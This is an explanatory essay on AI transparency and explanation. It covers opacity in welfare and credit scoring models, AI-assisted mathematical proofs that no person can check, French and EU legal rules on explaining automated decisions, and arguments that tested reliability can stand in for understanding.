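# Complete transparency and explanations beyond human comprehension in AI-assisted government and research

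## Transparency, explanation and understanding

Government agencies and researchers increasingly rely on automated systems whose workings no person can follow, and some of these systems now produce findings that no person can follow either. Most of these systems are built with machine learning. A programmer gives a learning program many examples of a task instead of writing out the rules, and the program adjusts a model (a mathematical function from inputs to outputs) until its outputs fit the examples. This method can pick up patterns that people would miss, but the finished model can be too complicated for anyone, even its builders, to read as a set of reasons. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about when an institution may use such a system. Some would allow it only if somebody can fully explain the system. Others think that something else, such as a long record of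 tested accuracy, can replace an explanation.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a welfare agency runs claims for housing support through a model that its vendor trained on past claims. The model combines three hundred items from a claimant's file into a score, and the agency refuses her claim because the score falls below a threshold. When she asks why, her caseworker can see the file and the score but does not know how the file led to the score.

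In a real case from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he did not publish a traditional proof because a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. He supplied about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step against stated axioms and definitions. A day later, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean reported that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

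The claimant has to live with a result she cannot follow, while other mathematicians can choose whether to build on a proof they cannot follow. Both cases raise the question of what could entitle people to accept a result when nobody can trace how it was reached. They differ in that the proof either holds or fails, whereas the agency's model could apply a bad rule without error.

### Four terms

Transparency is access to information about how a system is built and how it runs, whether or not anyone can understand that information. Many people use the word more broadly. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) extends it to how a model is explained, the words or images used to explain it, the audience's ability to understand the explanation, and the legal balance between openness and secrecy. The narrow sense is useful because it allows for a system that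 is fully transparent but that nobody understands. Data collection notices on websites in the European Union are a similar case. The paper cites studies in which most consumers did not understand such notices, or ignored them because there was too much to read.

An explanation is an account that someone gives to help someone else understand why a system gave an output or why a finding holds. Different audiences need different explanations. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt et al., 2018) points out that the builders of a system need to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while a person subject to its decisions is more likely to want to know whether they were treated fairly or what to do differently next time. A claimant may need only a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome, such as two more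 months of rent receipts. An engineer looking for a fault would learn little from it. An explanation can also satisfy its audience and be false of the system. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation matches what the system does.

To understand an account is to grasp how its parts depend on one another well enough to apply it to new cases. The caseworker understands the scoring model in this sense if she can predict the score of a claimant whose file is slightly different. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) take a similar test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which is whether a person can run the model in their head, at least in part. They admit that this notion of understanding doesn't cover why the model behaves as it does, but they think any richer notion would have to include it.

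Justification consists of reasons why a decision or system is right or acceptable by some standard, and these can be separate from what caused the decision. If the agency finds that a clerk typed the claimant's income with an extra zero, that fully explains the refusal but does not justify it. The Lean proof is the reverse case, since the checker's verdict is a good reason to believe the theorem but doesn't explain why it is true. Much of the demand for explanation is a demand for justification. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explaining AI treats explanations as a way for people to assess whether a decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas hold that explanations are necessary for this but not sufficient.

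### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when its users or subjects do not or cannot know its relevant workings. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine learning algorithms together with the scale at which they work. The refused claim could easily involve all three. The vendor may treat the model as a trade secret, or the agency may hide its criteria so that claimants cannot tailor their files to them. If the agency publishes the code, the claimant probably cannot read it, and a programmer who can read it will still find that the model has too many interacting parts to follow.

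Disclosure ends secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill, but neither addresses the problem of scale. Selbst and Barocas add that secrecy and the need for expertise are not peculiar to machine learning; a bank manager who uses no computer but keeps his lending criteria private is just as opaque to the people he turns down. One case in mathematics combines secrecy and scale. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underpins much of physics. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that the company then withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Publication would quickly end the secrecy, but mathematicians would still have to read the proof's 1,147 pages.

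Philosophers of science had already studied opacity that comes from scale. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) discussed simulations, in which a computer carries out so many steps between the scientist's equations and the result that nobody can check them all. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at time t if and only if X does not know at t all the elements of the process that bear on knowing the result. The process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all of those elements.

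Both definitions are relative to a knower, and what counts as a relevant element can also vary. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of its justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Under both definitions, a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, responds by treating opacity as a matter of degree, which seems closer to how scientists talk about their own methods. Reaching a result through an opaque process also does not rule out reaching it through a transparent one. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer, the opacity between model and application would disappear. Similarly, someone may find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis short enough to publish in a journal.

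### Three ways an explanation can exceed people

An explanation can simply be too long to survey. The clearest example is the full description of a language model, which consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has set. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, point out that the program and the weights together describe the model's behaviour completely, since anyone who has them can compute whatever the model would do. Take a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, and store each weight in 8 bits:

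7 billion × 8 = 56 billion bits

For reading speed, Suzuki and Wang use 238 words a minute, a measured average for English non-fiction, and 4.6 characters a word. A character of plain English text takes 7 bits in the standard ASCII code, and a year has 525,600 minutes, so a person who read day and night would get through

238 × 4.6 × 7 × 525,600 ≈ 4 billion bits a year

and would need about 14 years to finish. At eight hours a day, with no days off, it would take about 42. Both figures are generous, because they assume that a person can take in arbitrary numbers as fast as ordinary prose. At one weight a second, the reading would last some 222 years without a break. Remembering it all is further out of reach still: the record for reciting pi from memory is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, roughly one part in 240,000 of the weights.

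*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges about cartographers who drew a map as large as the empire it represented, which later generations found useless. A model's weights are like this map, complete but too large to serve as an explanation. A shorter description leaves things out, and Suzuki and Wang prove that a completely faithful explanation of a model that performs a complex task well cannot always be short.

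Even a short explanation can be impossible to understand if it relies on concepts that nobody has. Demichelis gives the example of the number 0.42 at neuron 456, one of the small calculating units in a neural network. The number is visible but corresponds to nothing that a person could name. Selbst and Barocas mention that image-recognition models can construct features with no equivalent in human thought, but they considered this a lesser worry for decisions such as credit, where experts usually pick the inputs by hand (length of employment, for instance). That was reasonable in 2018, but an agency that now gives a claimant's letters to a language model loses the protection of hand-picked inputs.

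Even a reader with unlimited patience can fail to understand a complete record if they lack the right concepts. Humphreys borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts.

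People can also read some explanations line by line without being able to hold the overall logic in mind. The closest recent example is OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI model drafted the 166-page manuscript, and a specialist can read all of it. Yet the mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) had learned very little from it, even though they believed it was correct. It is unclear whether this is a limit of the human mind or just the result of bad writing. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

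Selbst and Barocas describe four mathematical properties that affect how hard a decision rule is to hold in mind: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. In a linear model, each extra month of rent arrears moves the claimant's score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, the amount may vary, but each extra month moves the score in the same direction. In a continuous model, a tiny change in the file cannot produce a large change in the score. Without these three properties, a caseworker who knows how the model treated one file can no longer work out how it will treat the next. Dimensionality is the number of variables. With only 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 435 pairs that might interact and more than a billion possible files (2³⁰), even if every rule in the model is a plain sentence.

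### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can inspect them in practice. They distinguish inscrutable models from *nonintuitive* ones, though people often confuse the two. People can read the rules of a nonintuitive model but cannot think of a sensible explanation for why those rules should hold.

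Suppose the agency's model used a single rule and refused anyone who had changed phone numbers twice in the past year and applied on a Monday. The claimant could use this rule to predict every decision correctly, but she would still want to know why applying on a Monday matters. Selbst and Barocas avoid calling such a rule "counterintuitive" because she had no expectation for it to contradict.

An inscrutable model needs a manageable description of its rules. A nonintuitive model already has one, but people don't know why the rules are what they are. The model does not contain that reason, so Selbst and Barocas look for it in how the model was developed, including the options that the developers considered and rejected. They doubt that insisting on causes instead of correlations would help much, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. Even an interpretable model (one simple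 enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short points table) can award points for baffling things.

### What exceeds one person and what exceeds everyone

The figure of 14 years was for a single reader. With about five thousand readers per shift, people working around the clock could read the same weights in about a day. Scientists have long divided up work that no one person could follow from end to end. Humphreys acknowledges the parallel but denies that it extends to computer simulation, where he thinks the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. "Nobody can follow this" can therefore mean that it is beyond each person separately or beyond all of them together, and the second claim is much stronger.

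More readers clearly help when an explanation is too long for one person, but not when they all lack a concept it requires, at least until one of them works it out and teaches it to the rest. It is less clear whether they help when an explanation is readable in parts but too intricate for one mind. Five thousand readers who each know only their own section of the model's weights do not collectively know why the model refused the claim. A research team whose members explain their parts to one another may do better, though philosophers disagree about whether the team then understands something that none of its members does.

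### Five positions

There are five main answers to the question of when people may rely on a system or a finding that they cannot follow:

1. People must be able to understand decisions about themselves, so a public body should not use a system for such decisions unless it can fully explain them.
2. Trust in a computer's output can rest on the proven reliability of the process, without insight into how the process works, a view known as computational reliabilism.
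3. Understanding can belong to a group whose members each hold only part of the account, and this group understanding can do the work of individual comprehension.
4. A public body owes people a system-level justification, which is a public defence of the whole decision system, including its aims, its design choices and its effects on different people.
5. Machines can teach people what they have found, new concepts included, so that human understanding catches up with the results.

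## The case that people must be able to understand decisions made about them

The demand that officials explain their decisions is older than computers, and the moral case for it applies to any large bureaucracy. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. on a charge that nobody can tell him, and the state executes him a year later. Its second example is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers and used its ratings in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex, its makers kept the details secret, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had seen colleagues go, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

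### Reasons to plan, object and argue

Vredenburgh thinks Josef K. and the teachers both lacked what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This means being able to plan around the rules, to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and to have one's interests heard when someone sets the rules. The housing claimant needs to know before she applies which documents will count. After a refusal, she needs to know what the agency believed about her, or she will never find the clerk's extra zero. To argue that rent arrears shouldn't count against people who need help with rent, she has to know that they do. The three abilities also depend on one another, since planning for years around a set of rules makes little sense if nobody will correct an error at the end.

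Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may choose to do, and she sets three conditions that must hold before an interest gives rise to a right. The interest must be weighty, widely shared and under threat. The limit must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. The burden it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. She restricts the argument to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people make rules for others, and knowledge of those rules is spread among many officials. An institution is non-voluntary if people can't avoid its power or can hardly do without something it provides. A welfare agency easily meets both tests, and so do some private firms.

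She asks for less than a full explanation of how the model works. Decision-makers would have to give the rules they apply, the reasons for those rules, and an account of what drives outcomes across all cases. Experts would be available free of charge to help people use this information. Claimants would not receive a trace of how the model processed their own files.

Some philosophers deny even this much. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming article, argues that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. The dispute depends largely on Vredenburgh's second condition. If an independent appeal body could find and correct errors just as well without telling the claimant anything, her interest in having mistakes corrected would not require an explanation, but her interest in planning still would, because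 no appeal body can decide for her which papers to collect.

### What those in power owe everyone else

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people in power owe explanations first to the political community, and only then to the person whose case they decided. Suppose an agency refuses a claimant by a method that no law allows, but she was in fact ineligible. She may have no complaint about the result, but Lazar argues that her fellow citizens still have a complaint, because they have a collective right to settle who exercises power over them and how.

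Lazar defines power as one-way control, in which some people can shape the prospects, options and attitudes of others who can't do the same to them. He argues that such power conflicts with individual freedom, equality between citizens and a community's control over its own affairs, even when it produces good results. People who govern must also follow proper procedures (clear rules known in advance, like treatment of like cases, a chance to contest) and must have the right to govern, which Lazar takes to come from democratic authorisation. From this he derives a *publicity requirement*, which says that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those who govern them are doing so legitimately and with proper authority. They can't do that unless the people in power can explain their decisions.

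Lazar's argument depends mainly on the publicity requirement, which he defends with an example. A town uses a computer to choose a hundred residents at random as special litter constables. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish that you did not drop. The town did choose this person, but nobody can show it. Lazar thinks that the order gives you no reason to obey and that secret authority is not authority at all.

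Australia's "Robodebt" system shows what an explanation can uncover. It automatically sent thousands of debt notices to people it marked as overpaid in benefits. A class action later revealed that the algorithm averaged people's income, a rule that, as Lazar puts it, it had no business applying. The system did not rely on a neural network, and lawyers could see what was wrong with the rule once someone stated it.

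Lazar wants officials to be able to say which rules a system applied, what data it learned from, whether a small change in the file would have reversed the result, what part particular people played, and who authorised them, in a chain that leads back to the public. He does not ask them to explain the technical workings of complex models. They need not write all this out for every decision, as long as they could produce it on request. They may also explain a decision system as a whole instead of each case, which brings him close to people who would replace individual explanations with a public defence of the system. But he does not think justification is enough, because officials could argue convincingly that the claimant deserved her refusal without showing citizens how the agency reached it or whether it had the authority to do so.

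Lazar's standard is open to dispute because it is unclear how much a competent citizen must work out alone. Few citizens could inspect a model with three hundred inputs. If they may rely on auditors and journalists, the standard is realistic, but then specialists understand the decisions and most people trust the specialists. Lazar does say that democratic citizenship requires knowledge and effort from people, and that nobody has to tailor an explanation to each person's limits.

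### The French rule

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) turned a similar idea into law. The Conseil, France's constitutional court, can review a bill before it becomes law. French law had prohibited public services from making fully automated decisions about individuals since 1978, according to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) by the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that protects users of public services. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a government bill to relax the ban.

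The senators argued that an administration which decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to appraise individual situations. They were more worried about self-learning algorithms, because officials may not know which rules produced a decision if the algorithm can revise the rules it applies. They argued that the state would in effect be handing software the power to make regulations, which the French constitution gives to the Prime Minister. They added that regulations must be public, and the state cannot publish rules in advance if the software has not yet produced them.

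The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the bill's provision on algorithmic decisions, but it did so by reading strict limits into it. It held that the provision let an administration use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria that the body in charge had fixed in advance, so no one was giving away the power to make rules. It then set out three conditions for a decision that rests on an algorithm alone:

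1. The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the administration must give the person its main characteristics on request. If the administration can't disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.
2. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. A judge can review the case afterwards and can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
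3. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership.

The body in charge must also understand and control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil therefore concluded that a decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

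This bar covers only models that change their own rules unsupervised. It doesn't apply if a vendor trains a model, freezes it, has the agency test and approve it, and repeats the process a year later. The duty of mastery is harder to satisfy. An agency that has approved a three-hundred-item model still can't explain in detail how the model treated the claimant if nobody can follow the interactions between the items. It is also debatable whether the agency "fixed the rules in advance" when a training program found them. On a strict reading, the decision excludes many frozen models as well as the self-revising ones, though the Conseil did not say so.

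Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists four other duties of French administrations: to publish general information about the algorithms they use, mention the algorithm in the decision, explain it to the person on request, and disclose its source code. He reports that they build most of these algorithms themselves, including the ones that calculate family allowances and income tax, so a vendor's trade secrets should matter less in France than in many countries.

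The Defender of Rights had received few complaints about algorithms by 2024. It explained that people complain about the outcome of a decision because they can't see the process that produced it, or don't even know the process was automatic. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that users are getting the explanations they are entitled to. Some complaints pointed to possible systemic problems, especially with Affelnet, an online procedure that assigns pupils to schools. Drawing on court rulings and academic work, the Defender also questioned what kind of explanation people were receiving, and how much humans contributed to decisions that administrations called only "partially automated". The human contribution matters because the strictest French rules apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so an agency can avoid them by having an official click "confirm".

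### A phone contract in Vienna

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

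The company gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough, and the ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a second Austrian court asked an expert what the company had to hand over. His list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. He added a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The second court had also noticed that the score the company sent CK showed very good credit, while the assessment that led to her being refused the contract had found her unable to pay ten euros a month.

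The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It compared the word "meaningful" across the EU's official languages, where it can suggest useful, relevant, important or easy to understand, and treated these senses as complementary. The Court also relied on the right's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used. Complexity does not excuse a company from this duty. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also understand how the system used those data.

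The judges then ruled that a company cannot comply merely by sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A company could therefore be completely transparent and still fail to explain a decision. The Court of Justice did not forbid disclosure of the formula, but the expert's list, however thorough, would not have helped most people in CK's position understand the decision.

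The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful to the system as well as short enough for CK to follow. The explanation "equal weighting" was short and easy to follow, but it did not account for the assessment that lost CK her contract. The court told the company to explain the difference. Suzuki and Wang proved that a completely faithful explanation cannot always be short, which suggests that the two requirements will conflict for some models.

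The court also held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. It ruled that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The French approach is stricter on this point because it stops the state from relying solely on a secret algorithm.

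### A refused loan, with numbers

The Court of Justice suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation. Take a bank that lends to anyone who scores at least 550 on this formula:

score = 420 + (monthly income ÷ 20) + (15 × years in current job) − (debt ÷ 100)

An applicant earns €2,400 a month, has been in her job for two years and owes €5,000. Her score is 420 + 120 + 30 − 50 = 520, so the bank refuses her. Any one of three changes would have made up the missing 30 points.

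| Change to her file | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of €3,000 instead of €2,400 | 420 + 150 + 30 − 50 = 550 |
| Four years in her job instead of two | 420 + 120 + 60 − 50 = 550 |
| Debt of €2,000 instead of €5,000 | 420 + 120 + 30 − 20 = 550 |

The bank can tell her, "We would have lent to you if you had earned €3,000 a month." She can act on that without seeing the formula. If she already earns €3,000, she has found a mistake in her file. The bank can give such explanations without understanding its model, because a computer can change one input at a time and rerun the model until the decision changes. This makes counterfactuals attractive for models that nobody can understand.

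But counterfactuals can also mislead. Suppose the model has also learned a rule that takes 40 points from anyone who has spent less than three years in their job and owes less than €2,500, perhaps because such people in the training data had little record of repaying anything. The rule doesn't affect the applicant's original score, and the bank's statement about her income is still true. She gets a raise to €3,000, as the bank said she should, and uses her savings to cut her debt to €2,000, which most people would expect to help. Her new score is 420 + 150 + 30 − 20 − 40 = 540, and the bank refuses her again. A counterfactual describes one alternative version of a file, and it is a poor guide to other versions when the model's rules interact.

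Counterfactuals mainly support two of Vredenburgh's three abilities, by helping the applicant plan, within limits, and spot false data. They do little to help her argue that the rule is unfair, because she never sees the rule. Lazar proposes that officials could also use them to test for discrimination, by changing only a person's race in the file and seeing whether the decision changes. He warns that this test can miss discrimination, because a model can infer race from other data that the test leaves unchanged.

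### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two provisions on explanation. Article 13, which would help the caseworker, requires builders to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Builders must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Article 86 lets a person such as the claimant demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if an organisation based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

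"High-risk" here mostly means the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment, migration, law enforcement and access to essential services such as welfare. Article 86 excludes one of these listed categories, critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already grant the same right. It improves on the GDPR mainly by also covering decisions in which a human takes part, so a claimant keeps the right even if an official clicks "confirm". But it requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, not of the logic inside the system, so an agency might comply without saying much about why the score was low.

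In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed rules for high-risk systems that were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and a need for more guidance. According to Holistic AI's copy of *Article 113*, which sets the dates, the Act as a whole still applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III do not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Those sections include Article 13 and also Article 14, which covers human oversight. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which none of the exceptions mentions, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

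This leaves sixteen months in which an agency has to explain the part that a system played, but the vendor doesn't yet have to supply the information that would help the agency interpret it. An agency could also argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to during that time. The article covers high-risk systems, and the provision that classes the Annex III uses as high-risk is postponed until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Annex III already names the systems, and that the legislators chose exactly what to postpone and did not include Article 86. The dates in Article 113 support the claimant, but they don't settle what "high-risk" means in the meantime.

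Some systems will remain outside the new rules even after December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that vendors may keep supplying a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, without extra obligations, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

### If a model cannot be explained

A vendor might object that the law requires the impossible, because a complex model gets its accuracy from patterns that no one could summarize honestly in a way the claimant would understand.

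This is less of a problem for the Court of Justice's test than for the French one. The Court wants people to know which data counted and perhaps what would have changed the result, and an agency can often find that out by experiment. The Conseil wants an explanation "in detail", which may well be impossible for some models. Defenders of the French rule can accept this and reply that such a model should not decide alone. No agency has a right to use a particular piece of software on the public, so if the software can't meet the conditions for governing people, the agency has to do something else. It can choose an interpretable model, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues is often just as accurate, or it can treat the complex model's output as advice and have an official decide on grounds the official can state and defend.

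The second option only works if the official could really have decided otherwise, and the Defender of Rights' doubts about "partially automated" decisions suggest that often she couldn't. The French rule for appeals is stricter on this point, since the administration has to reach a decision that doesn't rest solely on the algorithm. That takes staff and time, and delays also harm claimants who need housing support.

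Another objection is that human officials can't explain themselves either, because people often invent reasons after the fact, so it may seem unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. Lazar answers that a human caseworker can still show what procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave and whether she had the authority to decide, and that institutions don't need access to her private thoughts. He asks for the same information when a computer is involved.

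The loss of accuracy is the hardest objection to dismiss. If the complex model makes fewer mistakes, ruling it out means some people will get wrong decisions that the model would have got right. Most patients would take an unexplained drug that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator, but he concedes that the drug is a good example, because researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients in a well-run health system have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. Government decisions often lack all three features. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a model predicts a new arrest, nobody will ever find out what the defendant would have done if released. The welfare agency is in a similar position with the claimants it turns away, and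 unlike a doctor, it saves money when it refuses.

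## The case that tested reliability can stand in for understanding

A patient who takes a drug whose mechanism is unexplained relies on the trials that tested it. Computational reliabilism holds that people can likewise rely on computer processes that have proved reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, in reply to Humphreys. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could hardly believe any simulation. Durán and Formanek compare them to mathematicians, who can't try every whole number but can prove things about all of them by methods such as induction, and they wanted something comparable for computing.

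### What makes a process reliable

The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. In the same way, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

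Goldman didn't require the believer to have any evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, but only at a second stage. A scientist may accept a result without following the calculation, but if she claims that her way of testing the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons. Those reasons depend on other methods, which need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. They describe four sources of reliability:

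1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and look for results that all of them share. In one case, two very different simulations of a flu epidemic agreed closely on when it would peak, though one of them infected 5% to 10% more of the population.
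3. A history of successes and failures. Programmers keep the techniques that have worked and drop the ones that haven't.
4. Expert knowledge. Specialists choose the assumptions and judge which results are believable.

Verification and validation are the strongest evidence because they rest on mathematics, whereas expert opinion alone is weak evidence and can be idiosyncratic. Experts matter more in climate science because there is too little data for thorough validation. None of the four kinds of evidence requires anyone to trace how a particular result was produced. A proof checker such as Lean is an extreme case of verification because it checks every step, so no person has to.

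Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that hospital staff may trust the doses if the system is reliable. They doubt that explanations would give staff a better reason. Engineers usually explain a complex model by running a second program that produces something readable, such as a heat map. A doctor then needs grounds to believe that the second program describes the model correctly, and she probably can't follow the second program either.

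This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations, the simplified accounts that people produce afterward. It doesn't apply to interpretable models, because a doctor can read a points table without a second program. Durán and Jongsma suspect that building only interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but they don't show this. They also count transparency as another indicator of reliability, so they don't reject it altogether. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, adds that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify a decision.

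Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, including accuracy and error rates. The second is whether the system builds on accepted scientific knowledge, and the third is whether it survives debate, replication and further testing by other people. He thinks the first two are not enough, even together. He defines reliability as how a system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, not just how it has performed so far.

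Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched the biomedical literature and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers who had proposed it largely agreed, and research on the drug continued. Durán thinks this public argument helped settle how far to trust the system. His theory therefore requires a good deal of understanding of the subject and of how people built the system. It drops only the requirement that someone follow the system's internal steps.

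### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century while still uncertain why it works. The philosopher Alex John London used these cases in 2019 to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes very well. Doctors rarely have such knowledge, so he thinks they should put careful testing ahead of explanation.

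London also points to the harm done by convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. A mistaken theory about how drugs act also led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying more often than those who weren't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though scientists usually have a theory of why each should work.

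These cases show that a theory can't replace a trial, but an explanation may still be useful once the trials are over. A randomised trial also shows that a drug caused the improvement, whereas the usual test of a model shows only that its outputs match existing answers. London accepts this, so he wants hospitals to compare models with ordinary care in forward-looking trials, use each model only for the task it passed, and audit it afterwards.

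The housing agency from the earlier example could do some of this by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again, including refused ones, without seeing the model's answer. A court has no such check on the predictions that keep defendants in jail.

### What American agencies must explain

US law may already let agencies use models on similar terms. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to say why. They argue that neither requires anything close to total transparency, and that an agency can give adequate reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. If they are right, an American housing agency would have to explain what its score measures and, in outline,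 how the model works. It wouldn't have to show an intuitive link between each input and the refusal, such as why a change of phone number matters.

Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that these models predict outcomes without identifying causes, so an official who needs a causal reason for a policy has to find it elsewhere. Selbst and Barocas also distrust intuition as a test. They think people use it, without noticing, to judge a model from a description of it. They ask for an account of how the model was developed, in addition to a description of the finished design.

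When Coglianese and Lehr wrote, officials in the United States used most government models only for advice, such as which restaurants to inspect or which tax returns to audit, and made the final decision themselves. Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers University, is more doubtful about ambitious uses. He takes administrative law to require that agencies judge people individually by criteria announced in advance, that regulations be a rational means to some end, and that decisions be open to the public and to outside review. He thinks AI strains all three. The first is the most difficult for the housing agency, because a document on the model's purpose and design might satisfy a court that the agency chose its system sensibly, but it would not tell the claimant which criteria she had failed.

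### Whether human officials are easier to understand

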